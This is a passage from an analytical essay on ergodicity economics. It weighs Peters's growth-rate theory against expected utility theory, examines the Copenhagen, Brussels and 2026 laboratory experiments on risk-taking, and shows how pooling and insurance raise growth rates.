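- If they prefer A to B, they also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, and likewise for any other odds. (This is independence.)

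Suppose that a person's wealth after a gamble could be $60, $100 or $150. By continuity, some chance of $150, with $60 otherwise, is exactly as good to them as a certain $100. Say that for this person the chance is 56%. Now consider a lottery with a 30% chance of $150, a 50% chance of $100 and a 20% chance of $60. By independence, the person can replace the $100 prize with a ticket that has a 56% chance of $150 and otherwise pays $60, and the lottery will be no better or worse. That leaves only two prizes, and the total chance of the larger one is:

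0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.56 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.58

This person should therefore prefer the lottery to a simple gamble that pays $150 with 57% probability and $60 otherwise, even though the gamble pays $111.30 on average and the lottery only $107.

If we call 1, 0.56 and 0 the utilities of the three prizes, the sum is an expected utility. The same steps work for any number of prizes. The averaging comes from the rule for calculating the overall probability of winning a two-stage lottery, and it does not require the person to play more than once or to have copies who share the prizes.

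Doctor and colleagues centre their reply on this question. They point out that whenever we decide under uncertainty, we imagine outcomes that will never happen, and that this involves no belief in parallel universes. Theories of welfare use similar formulas to add up over people, and theories of saving use them to add up over periods, but a shared formula does not make a theory of risk depend on a theory about time. Peters's own theory is the one that needs ergodicity, because it uses the expected change in v to stand for one person's long-run growth.

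Peters and Adamou find it remarkable that von Neumann left out the ergodicity problem, since he had helped found ergodic theory in the early 1930s. He probably left it out because his argument contains no time average that could differ from the expected value.

The axioms do leave out time in one respect. They treat a lottery whose prizes are tickets for a second lottery as equivalent to a single lottery with the same overall probabilities, so how long the person waits to learn the result makes no difference. *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?*, an essay by an economist, points out that people will pay to learn a result earlier even if they cannot act on it. Economists have theories that allow for this preference. Farmer notes that modern finance uses one from Kreps and Porteus, in which investors do not maximise expected utility over sequences of consumption.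 Taking time averages would not repair the omission, because it concerns when people learn things.

People also break the axioms. Maurice Allais showed in the 1950s that many would rather have $1 million for certain than a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million taken away from both options, so these preferences violate the independence axiom. Doctor and colleagues cite Allais when they grant that the theory often describes people badly. Such violations are a good reason to doubt the theory as a description of behavior, but they have nothing to do with ergodicity.

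### Do expected-utility maximisers end up with less utility?

Peters (2020) replied to Doctor and colleagues on the next page of *Nature Physics*. In later work he argues that expected utility theory fails by its own standard. *Expected-utility maximizers don't maximize utility*, a May 2025 post by Peters and Hulme, returns to the choice between a risky and a safe asset, with a safe rate of zero. An investor with isoelastic utility then puts μ/(ησ²) times their wealth into the risky asset. Peters and Hulme write that this multiple can take any value, so that outside a small range the investor destroys their own wealth.

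The range is not small in terms of η. An investor who buys the asset loses in the long run only by holding more than twice the growth-maximising amount, which requires an η below ½, the same limit as in the coin toss. Economists who model saving and investment usually set η at 1 or more. No one would bet against the asset here either, because that would require an η below 0, where the formula gives the worst choice instead of the best.

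The other example, the coin toss, assumes a player who cares only about expected money. A comment in *Exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism*, a forum thread, describes someone with square-root utility who is offered a 51% chance of doubling their wealth and a 49% chance of losing it all. They would refuse, because the bet's expected utility is 0.51 × √2 ≈ 0.72, less than the utility of 1 they already have. Expected utility theory can therefore recommend caution about ruin without using time averages.

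In a narrower sense, Peters and Hulme are right. After a long enough time, the growth-maximiser almost certainly has more wealth, and so more utility, than someone who stakes a different share. For a cautious person, the difference in utility can be tiny. In the earlier coin toss, a player with η = 2 has utility 1 − 1/x, where x is wealth as a multiple of the starting sum. After 1,000 rounds, the median utility is 0.991 for players who stake 12.5% and 0.998 for those who stake 25%. But the rare players who lose nearly everything at the larger stake have utilities below −499. Expected utility gives weight to these players and "utility in the long run" does not, so the two phrases describe different goals.

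### A higher growth rate that nobody would choose

Doctor and colleagues also argue that growth can be a bad criterion even when wealth multiplies. In their example, a person with $10,000 has to choose between two processes that run for three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round. Process B multiplies it by 10, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance each round of multiplying it by 10 to the power −200,000, which leaves essentially nothing. Measured in powers of ten, the average change per round is −3 for A, and for B it is:

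0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 200,000 ≈ −19

A therefore has the higher growth rate. After three rounds, A leaves the person with a thousandth of a cent, while B has a 99.97% chance of leaving them with $10 million. Almost everyone would choose B.

A growth-maximiser might answer that both processes shrink wealth and that a sensible person would refuse both. That doesn't help much, because if we replace A with keeping the $10,000, the growth rule still recommends turning down B, and most people would still take B.

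In this example, the two rules give different answers only if the loss in B leaves the person with less than about 10 to the power −40,000 of their original wealth, or nothing at all. If it left them with one cent, B would have by far the higher growth rate. The logarithm treats zero wealth as infinitely bad, so even the smallest chance of it outweighs any gain, which violates the continuity axiom. Most people do not behave like this, since they accept small risks of death for minor conveniences every time they drive.

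The isoelastic utility functions that economists favour have the same problem when η is 1 or more. They fall to minus infinity at zero wealth, so a person with any of them would also choose A. Expected utility theory avoids this bad advice only because it allows other functions, or because one can count future earnings as wealth, as Bernoulli did, so that nobody reaches zero.

People who follow the growth rule do come out ahead eventually. After about 6,900 rounds, half of the people who chose B have met the disaster and are behind those who chose A. By then, however, both groups have lost so much that they wouldn't notice losing the rest. The example shows that a growth rate can be a poor guide over a short horizon when there is a remote chance of ruin. It is not an objection to using the rule for ordinary investments without that risk.

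### The exchange in *Econ Journal Watch*

Ford and Kay went further in September 2023. They regard ergodicity economics as an old idea with a new justification, and argue that growth-maximising is always incompatible with expected utility theory and that no general theory of choice under uncertainty can do without psychology. In the same issue, Hulme and colleagues take them to be saying that the theory applies only where no measurable uncertainty remains, which would make it trivial. They reply that the uncertainty is large by any reasonable measure. In *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* (2024), Ford and Kay write that Hulme and colleagues misread them and that their criticism remains unanswered.

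The disagreement about uncertainty seems to depend on whether one measures the growth rate or wealth. Take an investment in shares with a drift of 7% and a volatility of 20%, so that its long-run growth rate is 5%. The growth rate that an investor actually gets is typically within two percentage points of 5% over 100 years, and within 0.2 points over 10,000 years. Wealth, however, becomes less certain with time. After 100 years, it typically ranges from about 20 to about 1,100 times the starting sum, a ratio of 55 between top and bottom. After 10,000 years, the ratio is about 2 × 10¹⁷. Hulme and colleagues are right that uncertainty does not go away, but the rule uses only the growth rate, so it can't guide a person who worries about the spread of possible wealth.

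Ford and Kay's claim that the two theories are always incompatible is defensible if growth-maximising means looking only at the infinite limit, but not if it means choosing the best expected change in v each round. Peters and Adamou prove that the second rule recommends the same choices as expected utility theory when the utility function is the ergodicity transformation. The long-run growth rate is a cruder measure. Someone who gives away half their wealth today and then invests as before has the same long-run growth rate, because the effect of a single halving vanishes when divided by an ever longer time. With logarithmic utility, this person is worse off.

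They also have a good case about psychology. *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?* lists the assumptions about people that ergodicity economics still needs, including that they perceive probabilities correctly and care about growth. The essay suggests that a professional gambler may want to maximise growth but that players in a friendly poker game often do not. The circumstances Peters describes can determine how to grow fastest, but not whether somebody wants to.

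### Earning, spending and the charge of pseudoscience

Toda asks how the theory could help an investor who lives for three periods: youth, middle age and retirement. In each period the investor receives income, decides how much to spend, and divides the rest between a safe and a risky asset. Toda says any first-year doctoral student in economics could write down this problem.

Suppose there is no risky asset and savings earn no interest. Someone earns $60,000 in youth, $90,000 in middle age and nothing in retirement. If each extra dollar of spending adds less utility than the last, and the three periods matter equally, the best plan is to spend $50,000 in each. The person saves $10,000 in youth and $40,000 in middle age, and spends it all in retirement. Under the rule of maximising growth in wealth, taken literally, this person would instead spend nothing and die with $150,000, because every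 dollar spent reduces wealth.

Doctor and colleagues raise the same difficulty. People want to avoid large temporary falls in income and to spend more while they are raising children, which no single growth rate can capture. A defender could subtract necessary spending from wealth first, as a firm subtracts its costs, but the answer would then depend on what the person considers necessary. Toda complained in February 2024 that he had seen little progress on such problems in 13 years. His criticism succeeds on this point, because the September 2026 version of Peters and Adamou's paper covers many kinds of wealth dynamics but still has people maximise wealth alone.

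His verdict that ergodicity economics is pseudoscience does not follow. He bases it on Karl Popper's criterion that a scientific theory must be refutable, yet his own paper derives the testable prediction that growth-maximising investors should hold a share (μ − r)/σ² of their wealth in the risky asset. Expected utility theory predicts only that the share is proportional to this, because η can differ between people and nobody observes it directly. The growth theory is therefore easier to refute here, and experimenters have tested it in the laboratory.

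Toda adds a list of warning signs from Wikipedia, such as exaggerated claims and lack of progress. He counts 22 papers that Peters had published, only three of them in journals even remotely related to economics. That may explain why economists have taken little interest, but it is weak evidence about whether the theory is right. It would be fairer to call the theory too narrow than to call it unscientific.

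### Do economists leave out time?

Doctor and colleagues answer that economists model change over time wherever it is central, as in finance, growth theory and the study of lifetime saving. Economists who study growth also routinely divide out the trend to get a steady quantity, which resembles what Peters does with v. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Ford objects that much work in ergodicity economics treats expected utility as fit only for static problems. A hundred rounds of the coin toss form a single lottery over final wealth, which an expected-utility maximiser can rank like any other.

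Expected utility theory relies on its user to put the dynamics in, and nothing in the theory forces anyone to do so. Even experts have left them out, as Chernoff and Moses did when their textbook promised a sure profit from repeating favourable games. Farmer's explanation of the coin toss is a subtler case. He attributes the gap between the two growth rates to Jensen's inequality, the theorem that the expected logarithm of a random quantity is lower than the logarithm of its expected value. This explains why −0.053 is lower than 0.049, but not why a single player who keeps going gets −0.053. Explaining that requires applying the law of large numbers along one history, which is the step Peters emphasises.

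Peters and Gell-Mann are also right that few gambles are isolated. Economists can include a gamble's later consequences by assigning utility to everything that follows from an outcome, but a researcher who asks someone about a single bet often does not know what that person expects to follow. Doctor and colleagues reply that time is everywhere but so are molecules and brains, and that we should not turn every economic problem into physics or neuroscience. This is a good answer to Peters's claim that time belongs at the centre of all economic theory, but it does not justify leaving time out of a problem in which gains compound.

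### Are utility functions unexplained?

Peters and Gell-Mann go too far in calling the theory circular on the grounds that a utility function only returns the choices that went into it. In the example with three prizes, the person's single answer of 56% determined the theory's prediction for every choice between two lotteries with those prizes, so the theory fails if the person chooses differently.

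The theory does not explain why the answer is 56%, but ergodicity economics does. If gains compound, a growth-maximiser is indifferent between a certain $100 and a gamble with a 55.7% chance of $150 and $60 otherwise. If gains add, the chance would have to be 44.4%. *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?* considers this an interesting way to pin down the utility function, although it rejects most of Peters's other arguments. According to the essay, economists rarely ask where a utility function comes from because their work doesn't usually require it. They usually infer one from people's choices to predict the effect of a new policy, or assume one to work out how a market will allocate resources.

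Both tasks require a function that stays the same when circumstances change. Peters and Adamou cite *Risky Curves*, a 2014 book by the economists Friedman, Isaac, James and Sunder, which finds that utility functions estimated in one setting are unstable outside it, and that their power to predict new choices is in the "poor-to-nonexistent range". This finding also covers generalisations of expected utility theory, so it weakens Doctor and colleagues' defence that economists moved on to better versions long ago. It doesn't establish that the predictions are poor because the theory ignores dynamics.

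Economists have other explanations for utility functions, some of which also start from growth. Collins points out that genes, unlike people, have copies. Suppose an animal can have one offspring for certain or take an even chance of 0.6 or 1.5 offspring on average. If each carrier of a gene takes this bet independently, the gene spreads by 5% a generation, so evolution favours animals that maximise the expected number of offspring. If one event, such as a drought, decides the outcome for all the carriers at once, the gene dies out at about 5% a generation, as in the coin toss. *Decision Theory and Stochastic Growth* (Steiner, Robson and Larry Samuelson, 2022) proves that maximising utility is equivalent to maximising growth when the risks are independent across individuals. Inherited tastes of this kind would stay much the same when a person moves from additive to multiplicative gambles,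 whereas Peters's theory predicts that the person's choices will change.

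## Do people change their risk-taking when the dynamics change?

Peters predicts that people's choices depend on the dynamics. Researchers can test this by giving the same people gambles whose gains add and gambles whose gains multiply, and estimating each person's risk-aversion parameter η for each kind. If η is a lasting trait, a person should have the same value for both. If people maximise growth, everyone's η should be 0 when gains add and 1 when they multiply.

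In *The Copenhagen experiment*, a blog post written before the first results came out, Peters describes two gambles for which the two predictions differ. Someone with 1,000 Danish kroner (about $150) chooses between two coin tosses. The first leaves them with either 820 or 1,500 kroner, and the second with either 450 or 2,240. The first gamble gains 160 kroner on average and the second gains 345, so the second is better if the gains and losses stay the same in every round. But if each round multiplies wealth by the same factors, the first gamble makes it grow by about 11% a round and the second by less than half a per cent. A growth-maximiser should therefore switch gambles when the dynamics change.

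Peters wrote that such a switch would falsify expected utility theory, but that a failure to switch would probably not falsify his own theory, because people might not care about the game or might adapt too slowly to a few hours of unfamiliar dynamics. This makes the test lopsided, although he thought a failure to switch quite likely and so was not counting on a positive result.

### Betting on a biased coin

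An earlier experiment looked only at wealth that compounds. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin that they knew would land heads 60% of the time. Most were students of economics and finance or young finance professionals. Under the Kelly criterion, a player would bet 20% of their money on heads every flip. Winnings were capped at $250, but players learned of the cap only when they got close to it.

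A player who bet between 10% and 20% of their money on every toss would have had a 95% chance of reaching the limit. Only 21% of the players reached it or came close, and 28% lost practically everything. Eighteen people bet all their money on a single toss, and 41 bet on tails at least once.

The average stake was 15%, which seems close to the Kelly criterion, but this is weak evidence that people maximise growth, because steady and erratic betting can have the same average. Someone who alternates between staking nothing and staking 30% also averages 15%, yet their money grows by only 0.7% a toss, compared with 1.9% for someone who stakes 15% every time. The experiment had no additive version, so we also can't tell from it whether people adapt to the dynamics.

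### The same people under both dynamics

In 2017 Oliver Hulme's group of neuroscientists in Copenhagen ran the experiment that Peters was writing about. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, by Meder and colleagues, reports results for 18 people, who each spent one day with additive dynamics and another with multiplicative dynamics. They started each day with 1,000 kroner and lay in a brain scanner watching nine abstract images, each of which had a fixed effect on their wealth. An image added or removed up to 428 kroner on the additive day and multiplied wealth by a factor between about 0.45 and 2.24 on the multiplicative day.

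After seeing each image 37 times, participants made 312 choices, each between two pairs of images. They knew that a coin toss would decide which image in the chosen pair counted, but they did not see the results. At the end of the day the researchers picked ten of the choices at random, applied them to each participant's wealth and paid out the total.

The most likely value of η was 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day. Every participant's estimate was higher on the multiplicative day, by 1.00 on average, which is the difference expected if people maximise the growth of their wealth. A model with η fixed near 0 on the additive day and near 1 on the multiplicative day explained the choices better than a single utility function for both days. It also did better than prospect theory, a psychological model in which losses count for more than gains.

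The raw choices support only part of this. On 25 of the 312 choices each day, linear and logarithmic utility favoured different gambles. In those cases, participants took the gamble favoured by logarithmic utility 72% of the time on the multiplicative day and 49% of the time on the additive day, when a person who always followed linear utility would never have taken it. Meder and colleagues report the additive result as moderate evidence against a preference for the linear choice. People became more cautious when gains multiplied, but on these choices they did not ignore risk when gains added. The estimate of 0.15 comes from fitting a curve to all 312 choices, most of which have the same answer under both rules.

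### Choosing against the clock

Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues avoided fitting a curve in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (2022). They analysed the online choices of 81 economics students in Brussels, who saw the actual numbers instead of images. Each student made 80 choices, ten of which were attention checks.

In the other 70, both gambles had the same expected value but one was riskier. For example, a student might choose between multiplying their capital by 1.3 or 0.8 and multiplying it by 1.1 or 1.0. Both average 1.05, but over time capital grows by about 2% a round with the first and almost 5% with the second. Under additive dynamics, two gambles with the same expected value also have the same growth rate, so the theory predicts no preference between them.

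Some of the students saw a clock counting up beside each choice, with no penalty for being slow. The clock reduced the median time for the whole task from 694 to 579 seconds. Timed students chose the safer gamble more often than untimed students under multiplicative dynamics, but equally often under additive dynamics. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues put the probability of so large a difference under multiplicative dynamics arising by chance at 7 × 10⁻⁵. Vanhoyweghen concludes in *The Brussels experiment* that people who act intuitively tend to favour long-run growth, and that people with time to think can be led astray.

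This is indirect evidence about adaptation, because the test compares timed with untimed students in each setting instead of comparing the same students' caution in both. The probability is also likely too small, because the calculation seems to treat every choice as independent. Each student made 35 choices per setting, and if some students are generally more cautious than others, the two groups could differ by chance more often than calculated. Another problem is that only the six students with the most capital at the end won a prize, which encourages anyone who thinks about it to take big risks. That might explain why the untimed students were bolder, although one would then expect the same difference under additive dynamics.

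### A larger experiment

Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, repeated the Copenhagen experiment with more people and a new design. The group, which includes Hulme and Peters, published its analysis plan before collecting the data. It planned to recruit between 50 and 150 participants, stopping within that range once the Bayes factor passed 10. A Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. The researchers recruited 68 people and analysed 58, after excluding eight who failed to learn the images and two who should not have been admitted.

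Each participant did an additive session and a multiplicative session in random order, starting each with 1,000 points. They watched nine images about 15 times each, then made 160 choices between pairs of images, with 2.2 seconds for each decision. Their wealth stayed on the screen throughout. After every choice, a coin toss picked one of the two images and the participant's wealth changed at once. Their payment was proportional to their final points and averaged about $75.

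For the group, the most likely η was 0.10 under additive dynamics and 1.06 under multiplicative dynamics. The 95% intervals were −0.08 to 0.27 and 0.66 to 1.46, so each includes the value that growth-maximising predicts. According to the researchers' preferred estimates, all 58 participants were more cautious under multiplicative dynamics. Differences in luck or in the variability of wealth did not explain the change.

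Still, people who were more cautious than others in one session tended to be more cautious in the other, with a correlation of 0.44. Growth maximisation alone can't explain this, because it predicts the same η for everyone in the same circumstances. Something personal seems to affect how people gamble, but age, income and standard questionnaires about attitudes to risk did little to predict a person's η.

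Skjold and colleagues did not expect η to match 0 and 1 exactly. They note that the game was short, that nobody could lose real money, and that they intervened when a participant's wealth became too high or too low for the choices to be informative. They therefore also tested a weaker prediction, that η is higher when gains multiply, and found very strong evidence for it too.

### How pooling affects the evidence

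The researchers estimated η in three ways. Without pooling, they estimated each person's η only from that person's choices, which are noisy. With full pooling, they treated all the choices as if one person had made them. Partial pooling moves each person's estimate towards the group's average, and moves it further when that person's choices provide little information. Partial pooling explained the data best, and the main results use it.

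The Bayes factor for an increase in η was more than 10⁴³. The average increase was about six times the standard deviation of the individual increases, so Skjold and colleagues called the dynamics the dominant source of variation.

Pooling inflates both numbers. It pulls everyone's additive estimate towards one average and everyone's multiplicative estimate towards another, so the individual increases bunch together around the difference between the two. A standard test then treats the 58 estimates as independent measurements, although each one contains information from the other 57. Suppose that the increases without pooling had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, which would give a Bayes factor of about 10⁸ for 58 people. If pooling cut the standard deviation to a sixth and left the mean alone, the same test would give more than 10⁴³ from the same choices.

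For the same reason, pooling could make a player who did not change appear to become more cautious, so the shift in all 58 players is weaker evidence than it sounds. But pooling does not seem to have created the effect. The estimates without pooling are more scattered, but their centre is still clearly away from the line on which η stays the same. The researchers also ran their analysis on simulated players with a constant η and recovered the values they had put in. The evidence that η typically rose is strong, though not as strong as 10⁴³ implies.

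### Hidden results and limits on payouts

A rise in η supports growth-maximising only if other theories do not predict it too. Discussing an early version of the 2017 experiment, Doctor and colleagues argued that ordinary economics could explain the result. They said it was wrong to apply utility to each choice separately, because participants received only a final payout. They added that participants could not have worked out the probabilities of the possible payouts, and that people tend to avoid risks when they do not know the odds. Compounding is harder to judge than adding, so on this account participants would avoid risk more when gains multiplied, whatever their utility function.

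Collins found another problem with the sequences participants saw while learning the images. The researchers had discarded any sequence in which wealth fell below zero or rose above 5,000 kroner. In Collins's simulations, only 2% of additive sequences stayed within those limits, and 90% fell below zero. Multiplicative sequences cannot fall below zero, but 92% rose above 5,000. Participants therefore learned from additive sequences without the worst stretches and multiplicative sequences without the best ones, which could have made them bolder on the additive day and more cautious on the multiplicative day.

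The 2026 design deals with much of this. Participants could see their wealth, every choice counted, and the learning sequences were random and unfiltered. The increase in η was about the same as before, so hidden results and filtered sequences are unlikely to have caused it.

The new design only partly fixes the problem with payouts. In the first experiment, participants could receive between 0 and 2,000 kroner a day. The lower limit protected them from the worst additive losses, although only about 4% of Collins's simulated payouts were below zero. The upper limit could matter more. Two good images in a row could turn 1,000 kroner into 5,000, so the limit made risky multiplicative gambles less valuable than they looked. Anyone who guessed these limits had a reason to be bold when gains added and cautious when they multiplied, which is what the researchers found. In 2026 the upper limit was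 5,000 kroner, about ten times the average payout, but participants still could not lose their own money.

### Could people simply be ranking the images?

Participants may have misjudged compounding, which is harder to rule out. Skjold and colleagues checked that people learned the images equally well in both sessions, but participants only had to pick the better of two images. They could do this by learning how the nine images ranked, without learning how large their effects were.

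This matters because of how the researchers spaced the images. In the additive session, the nine changes run from −407 to 440.5 points in fairly even steps. In the multiplicative session, the nine factors run from 0.427 to 2.164, and their logarithms rise in fairly even steps. A participant could ignore the dynamics, number the images from 1 (the worst) to 9 (the best), add up the two numbers in each gamble and pick the higher total. The totals differ in 92 of the experiment's 126 different choices, and in all 92 the gamble with the higher total also has the higher growth rate, in both sessions. This participant would look very much like a growth-maximiser, with an η close to 0 in the additive session and close to 1 in the multiplicative one.

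The same ranking trick works in the first experiment, where the steps were exactly even. Participants did not follow it strictly, because on the additive day they chose, about half the time, the gamble that only the logarithm favours, and strict ranking would never have led them to it. But that result counts equally against growth-maximising. In 2026 the researchers found that some other simple habits, such as sticking to the same side of the screen, did not explain the results. Ranking remains a possible explanation, and it is easy to do in 2.2 seconds. Using uneven steps or showing people the numbers, as in Brussels, would distinguish ranking from growth-maximising.

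### Could a fixed utility function explain the shift?

A person with a fixed utility function may also seem to change if they think ahead. Collins reports an argument of this kind by Adam Goldstein. *Expected Growth Criterion* (2022) likewise describes sceptics who think researchers should have compared growth-maximising with expected utility over many periods.

Suppose someone with $190 cares about the logarithm of their final wealth and is offered a coin toss that wins $50 or loses $40. They would refuse a single toss, because they would need more than $200 to accept it. But if they can also choose to toss a second time, they should accept the first toss. A win takes them to $240, where the second toss is worth taking, and a loss leaves them with $150, where they stop. Someone who studied only the first toss would conclude that their η was below 1. When gains multiply, as in the repeated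 coin toss, thinking ahead doesn't change this person's choices. One fixed utility function can therefore produce a lower η under additive dynamics than under multiplicative dynamics.

The effect could be large. Suppose that a person with x points expects to gain about g more by the end of an additive game. With logarithmic utility over the final total, they will behave at that moment as if their η were roughly:

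x / (x + g)

In the 2026 experiment, someone who always picked the gamble with the higher average would gain about 31 points per choice, or roughly 5,000 over the additive session, if the researchers never intervened. At the starting 1,000 points, this gives an η of about 0.17, well within the interval the researchers found.

Collins doubted that the argument applied to the first experiment, because participants could not see their wealth changing and so could not adjust to it. In the 2026 experiment they could, which makes the objection stronger. But there is some evidence against it. As the additive session goes on, x grows and g shrinks, so if the objection is right, η should rise to nearly 0.6 halfway through and approach 1 at the end. Skjold and colleagues found the same shift between sessions whether they used the first or the second half of the choices. This is not decisive, because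 the researchers sometimes intervened to control wealth, and choices reveal less about η when wealth is large compared with the stakes. A better test would compare growth-maximising directly with a fixed utility function over final wealth, whereas their analysis compares it with expected utility applied to one gamble at a time.

### Money outside the laboratory

Participants also had money outside the game, which none of these analyses includes. A growth-maximiser with 20,000 kroner in the bank and 1,000 in the game should hardly mind the risk, even when the game multiplies their winnings. Their estimated η would be about 0.05 instead of 1.

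Expected utility theory does no better if utility depends on total wealth. For this person to appear to have an η of 1 in the game, their η over total wealth would have to be about 21, far above the values economists normally use. Collins concludes that participants treated the game as separate from the rest of their finances, and that explaining why requires psychology or knowledge of their circumstances. Peters had listed real wealth among the reasons people might fail to switch, and his prediction seems to have succeeded partly because participants ignored theirs.

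Meder and colleagues claim only that at least some people can maximise growth under certain laboratory conditions, and they make no claim about how people handle real wealth. That still seems the right conclusion after the larger experiment.

### Who has run the tests

The three experiments that used both dynamics come from closely connected teams. Hulme worked on both Copenhagen experiments, and Peters co-wrote the paper on the second but had no part in the first. Hulme also wrote the 2023 reply to Ford and Kay with colleagues including Peters, Skjold, Steinkamp and Vanhoyweghen. These ties do not make the results wrong, and publishing the analysis plan in advance limited the researchers' freedom to adjust their methods to suit the theory. But an independent team might have chosen different rival theories to test.

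Other dynamics would provide a further test. *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* uses simulations to plan experiments with dynamics between additive and multiplicative. For example, if the square root of wealth rises or falls by fixed amounts, a growth-maximiser should have an η of ½. If those amounts were evenly spaced, someone who only ranks the images would also pass the test, so the experimenters would have to space them unevenly.

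## When does the expected value describe what people actually get?

A lone player who stakes everything in the repeated coin toss loses about 5% a round in the long run, while expected wealth grows by 5%. Peters, in *For to withhold is to perish*, shows that players can close this gap by sharing. Suppose two players start with $100 each, toss separate coins, pool their money after every round and split it equally. If one throws heads and the other tails, they have $150 and $60, so each begins the next round with $105. This happens half the time. Both win in a quarter of the rounds and both lose in another quarter, so the time-average growth rate is:

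¼ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 1.05 + ¼ ln 0.6 ≈ −0.002

The pair still loses about 0.2% a round. With three players, each round multiplies everyone's money by 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 or 0.6, depending on how many throw heads:

⅛ ln 1.5 + ⅜ ln 1.2 + ⅜ ln 0.9 + ⅛ ln 0.6 ≈ 0.016

The trio gains about 1.6% a round. After 100 rounds, a typical member has nearly five times the starting sum, compared with a little over 80% of it for someone in a pair and about 0.5% for someone playing alone. Expected wealth is about 131 times the starting sum in all three cases, but sharing makes it depend less on a few extremely lucky outcomes.

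A lone player can also avoid the loss by staking only 25% of their wealth, which gives growth of about 0.62% a round. A pair that shares its money and stakes half of it grows by about 1.2% a round, so sharing roughly doubles the growth rate even for players who already choose their stakes well.

### Larger groups

The general formula comes from geometric Brownian motion. Imagine N partners with equal wealth, the same drift μ and the same volatility σ, who pool and split their money after every short interval. Each has an independent random draw, and the average of N such draws has a variance N times smaller than a single draw. The partners therefore all experience a volatility of σ/√N instead of σ. The drift stays the same, so each partner's long-run growth rate is:

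μ − σ²/(2N)

As N grows, the partners' growth rate approaches μ, the growth rate of the expected value. The first partner removes half of Itô's correction, and each additional partner removes less than the one before.

In a group that doesn't share, wealth collects in a few hands, so the average eventually falls behind the expected value. Splitting the money equally prevents this by resetting each member's share of the total to 1/N. A large group that keeps sharing can therefore stay close to the expected value indefinitely, and so can each of its members.

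### Cooperation without altruism

A winner who shares gives up $45 of their $150, and could raise their expected wealth at every later date by keeping it. Biologists usually explain such generosity by an immediate benefit of working together, part of which returns to the giver because the partner repays the favour or carries the same genes. In *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation*, Peters and Adamou (2015) argue that no immediate benefit is necessary. The partners in their model have no special skills and do nothing for each other except share, yet they eventually outgrow those who keep everything. They suggest that this could explain how single cells first came to live in pairs, which were too simple to have gained new abilities such as swimming towards food.

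Biologists had long known that fluctuations slow the growth of a population. *The ergodicity solution of the cooperation puzzle* (Peters and Adamou, 2022) cites work on this from 1969 onwards, along with studies of foragers who share food and peasants who scatter their plots to avoid a total crop failure.

A stronger partner can gain from sharing with a weaker one. Suppose two people have σ² = 0.2, but one has a drift of 0.10 and the other 0.05. Alone, their growth rates are 0 and −0.05. If they share, both grow at 0.075 − 0.05 = 0.025. When the volatilities are equal, the stronger partner gains as long as the difference in drift is less than σ²/2.

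A member who leaves the trio to avoid sharing a win comes out ahead only for a while. Suppose one member throws heads and the others throw tails. Splitting the money would leave everyone with $90, but the winner can leave with $150. The winner's money then shrinks by about 5% a round instead of growing by 1.6%, and after about eight rounds they are typically worse off than if they had stayed. This prospect deters cheats only if other groups refuse to take them in, and Peters and Adamou suggest that cooperators could protect themselves by ignoring past exploiters. The deterrent also fails if everyone knows which round is the last, because the winner of that round loses nothing by leaving.

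The model assumes that sharing does not affect how hard people work, but in a group of 100 that shares equally, a member who earns an extra $100 keeps only $1 of it. If wealth has a volatility of 20% a year, sharing can raise growth by at most two percentage points, so a group whose average return falls by more than that would be better off not sharing. Peters recommends as much sharing as people can manage without unintended consequences, which may be far from complete sharing.

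Peters also claims that economists undervalue cooperation because the expected value already grows as fast as the wealth of an infinitely large cooperative. This is true of someone who cares only about expected money. But sharing leaves expected wealth unchanged and reduces the spread of possible outcomes, so expected utility theory also recommends sharing to anyone for whom each extra dollar adds less utility than the last.

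### A contract that helps both sides

Insurance is a way of sharing luck that people agree on in advance, and Collins sees the cooperation puzzle as a reframing of the insurance problem. In *Insurance makes wealth grow faster*, Peters and Adamou (2015) report that in 2014 the economist Kenneth Arrow described the failure to explain satisfactorily why insurance contracts exist as a major weakness of general equilibrium theory. These contracts are hard to explain because whatever one side gains in expected money, the other side loses.

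In their example, a shipowner with $100,000 sends a ship on a month's voyage. If the ship arrives, the owner gains $4,000. There is a 5% chance that it sinks, and replacing it costs $30,000. For a fee of $1,800, an insurer with $1 million offers to pay $34,000 if the ship sinks, which covers the ship and the lost profit. The expected payout is 5% of $34,000, or $1,700.

| | Expected gain in a month | Growth rate per month |
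|---|---|---|
| Shipowner without insurance | $2,300 | 1.94% |
| Shipowner with insurance | $2,200 | 2.18% |
| Insurer without the contract | $0 | 0% |
| Insurer with the contract | $100 | 0.007% |

The growth rates assume multiplicative dynamics. The rate is 0.95 ln 1.04 + 0.05 ln 0.70 for the uninsured owner and ln 1.022 for the insured owner. The contract transfers $100 in expected value from the owner to the insurer, but it raises the growth rates of both. Any fee between about $1,728 and $2,038 would raise both rates.

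Peters and Adamou explain why insurance looks pointless when judged by expected money. If 100 such owners pool their results and 95 of their ships arrive, each owner gets exactly $2,300, the expected value for an uninsured owner. Judging an owner's position by its expected value therefore treats the owner as already belonging to a perfect insurance scheme that charges no fee, and no real insurer can improve on that.

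The standard account also explains why both sides sign, as long as they have diminishing utility and differ in wealth or risk aversion. If they have the same logarithmic utility function and differ only in wealth, the calculation is identical to the one above. Peters and Adamou acknowledge this, and Bernoulli had used the same method for his merchant in 1738. The growth theory is more definite about the price, since it implies that this owner should never pay more than $2,038, whereas an owner with η = 2 would pay up to $2,466. Because both theories explain why insurance exists, only the amounts people pay could be evidence for one over the other. A growth-maximiser with $100,000 should pay only about 11 cents more than the expected loss of $50 to insure a $500 phone that has a 10% chance of breaking, so someone who pays $70 has a different reason.

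### When the insurer can rely on averages

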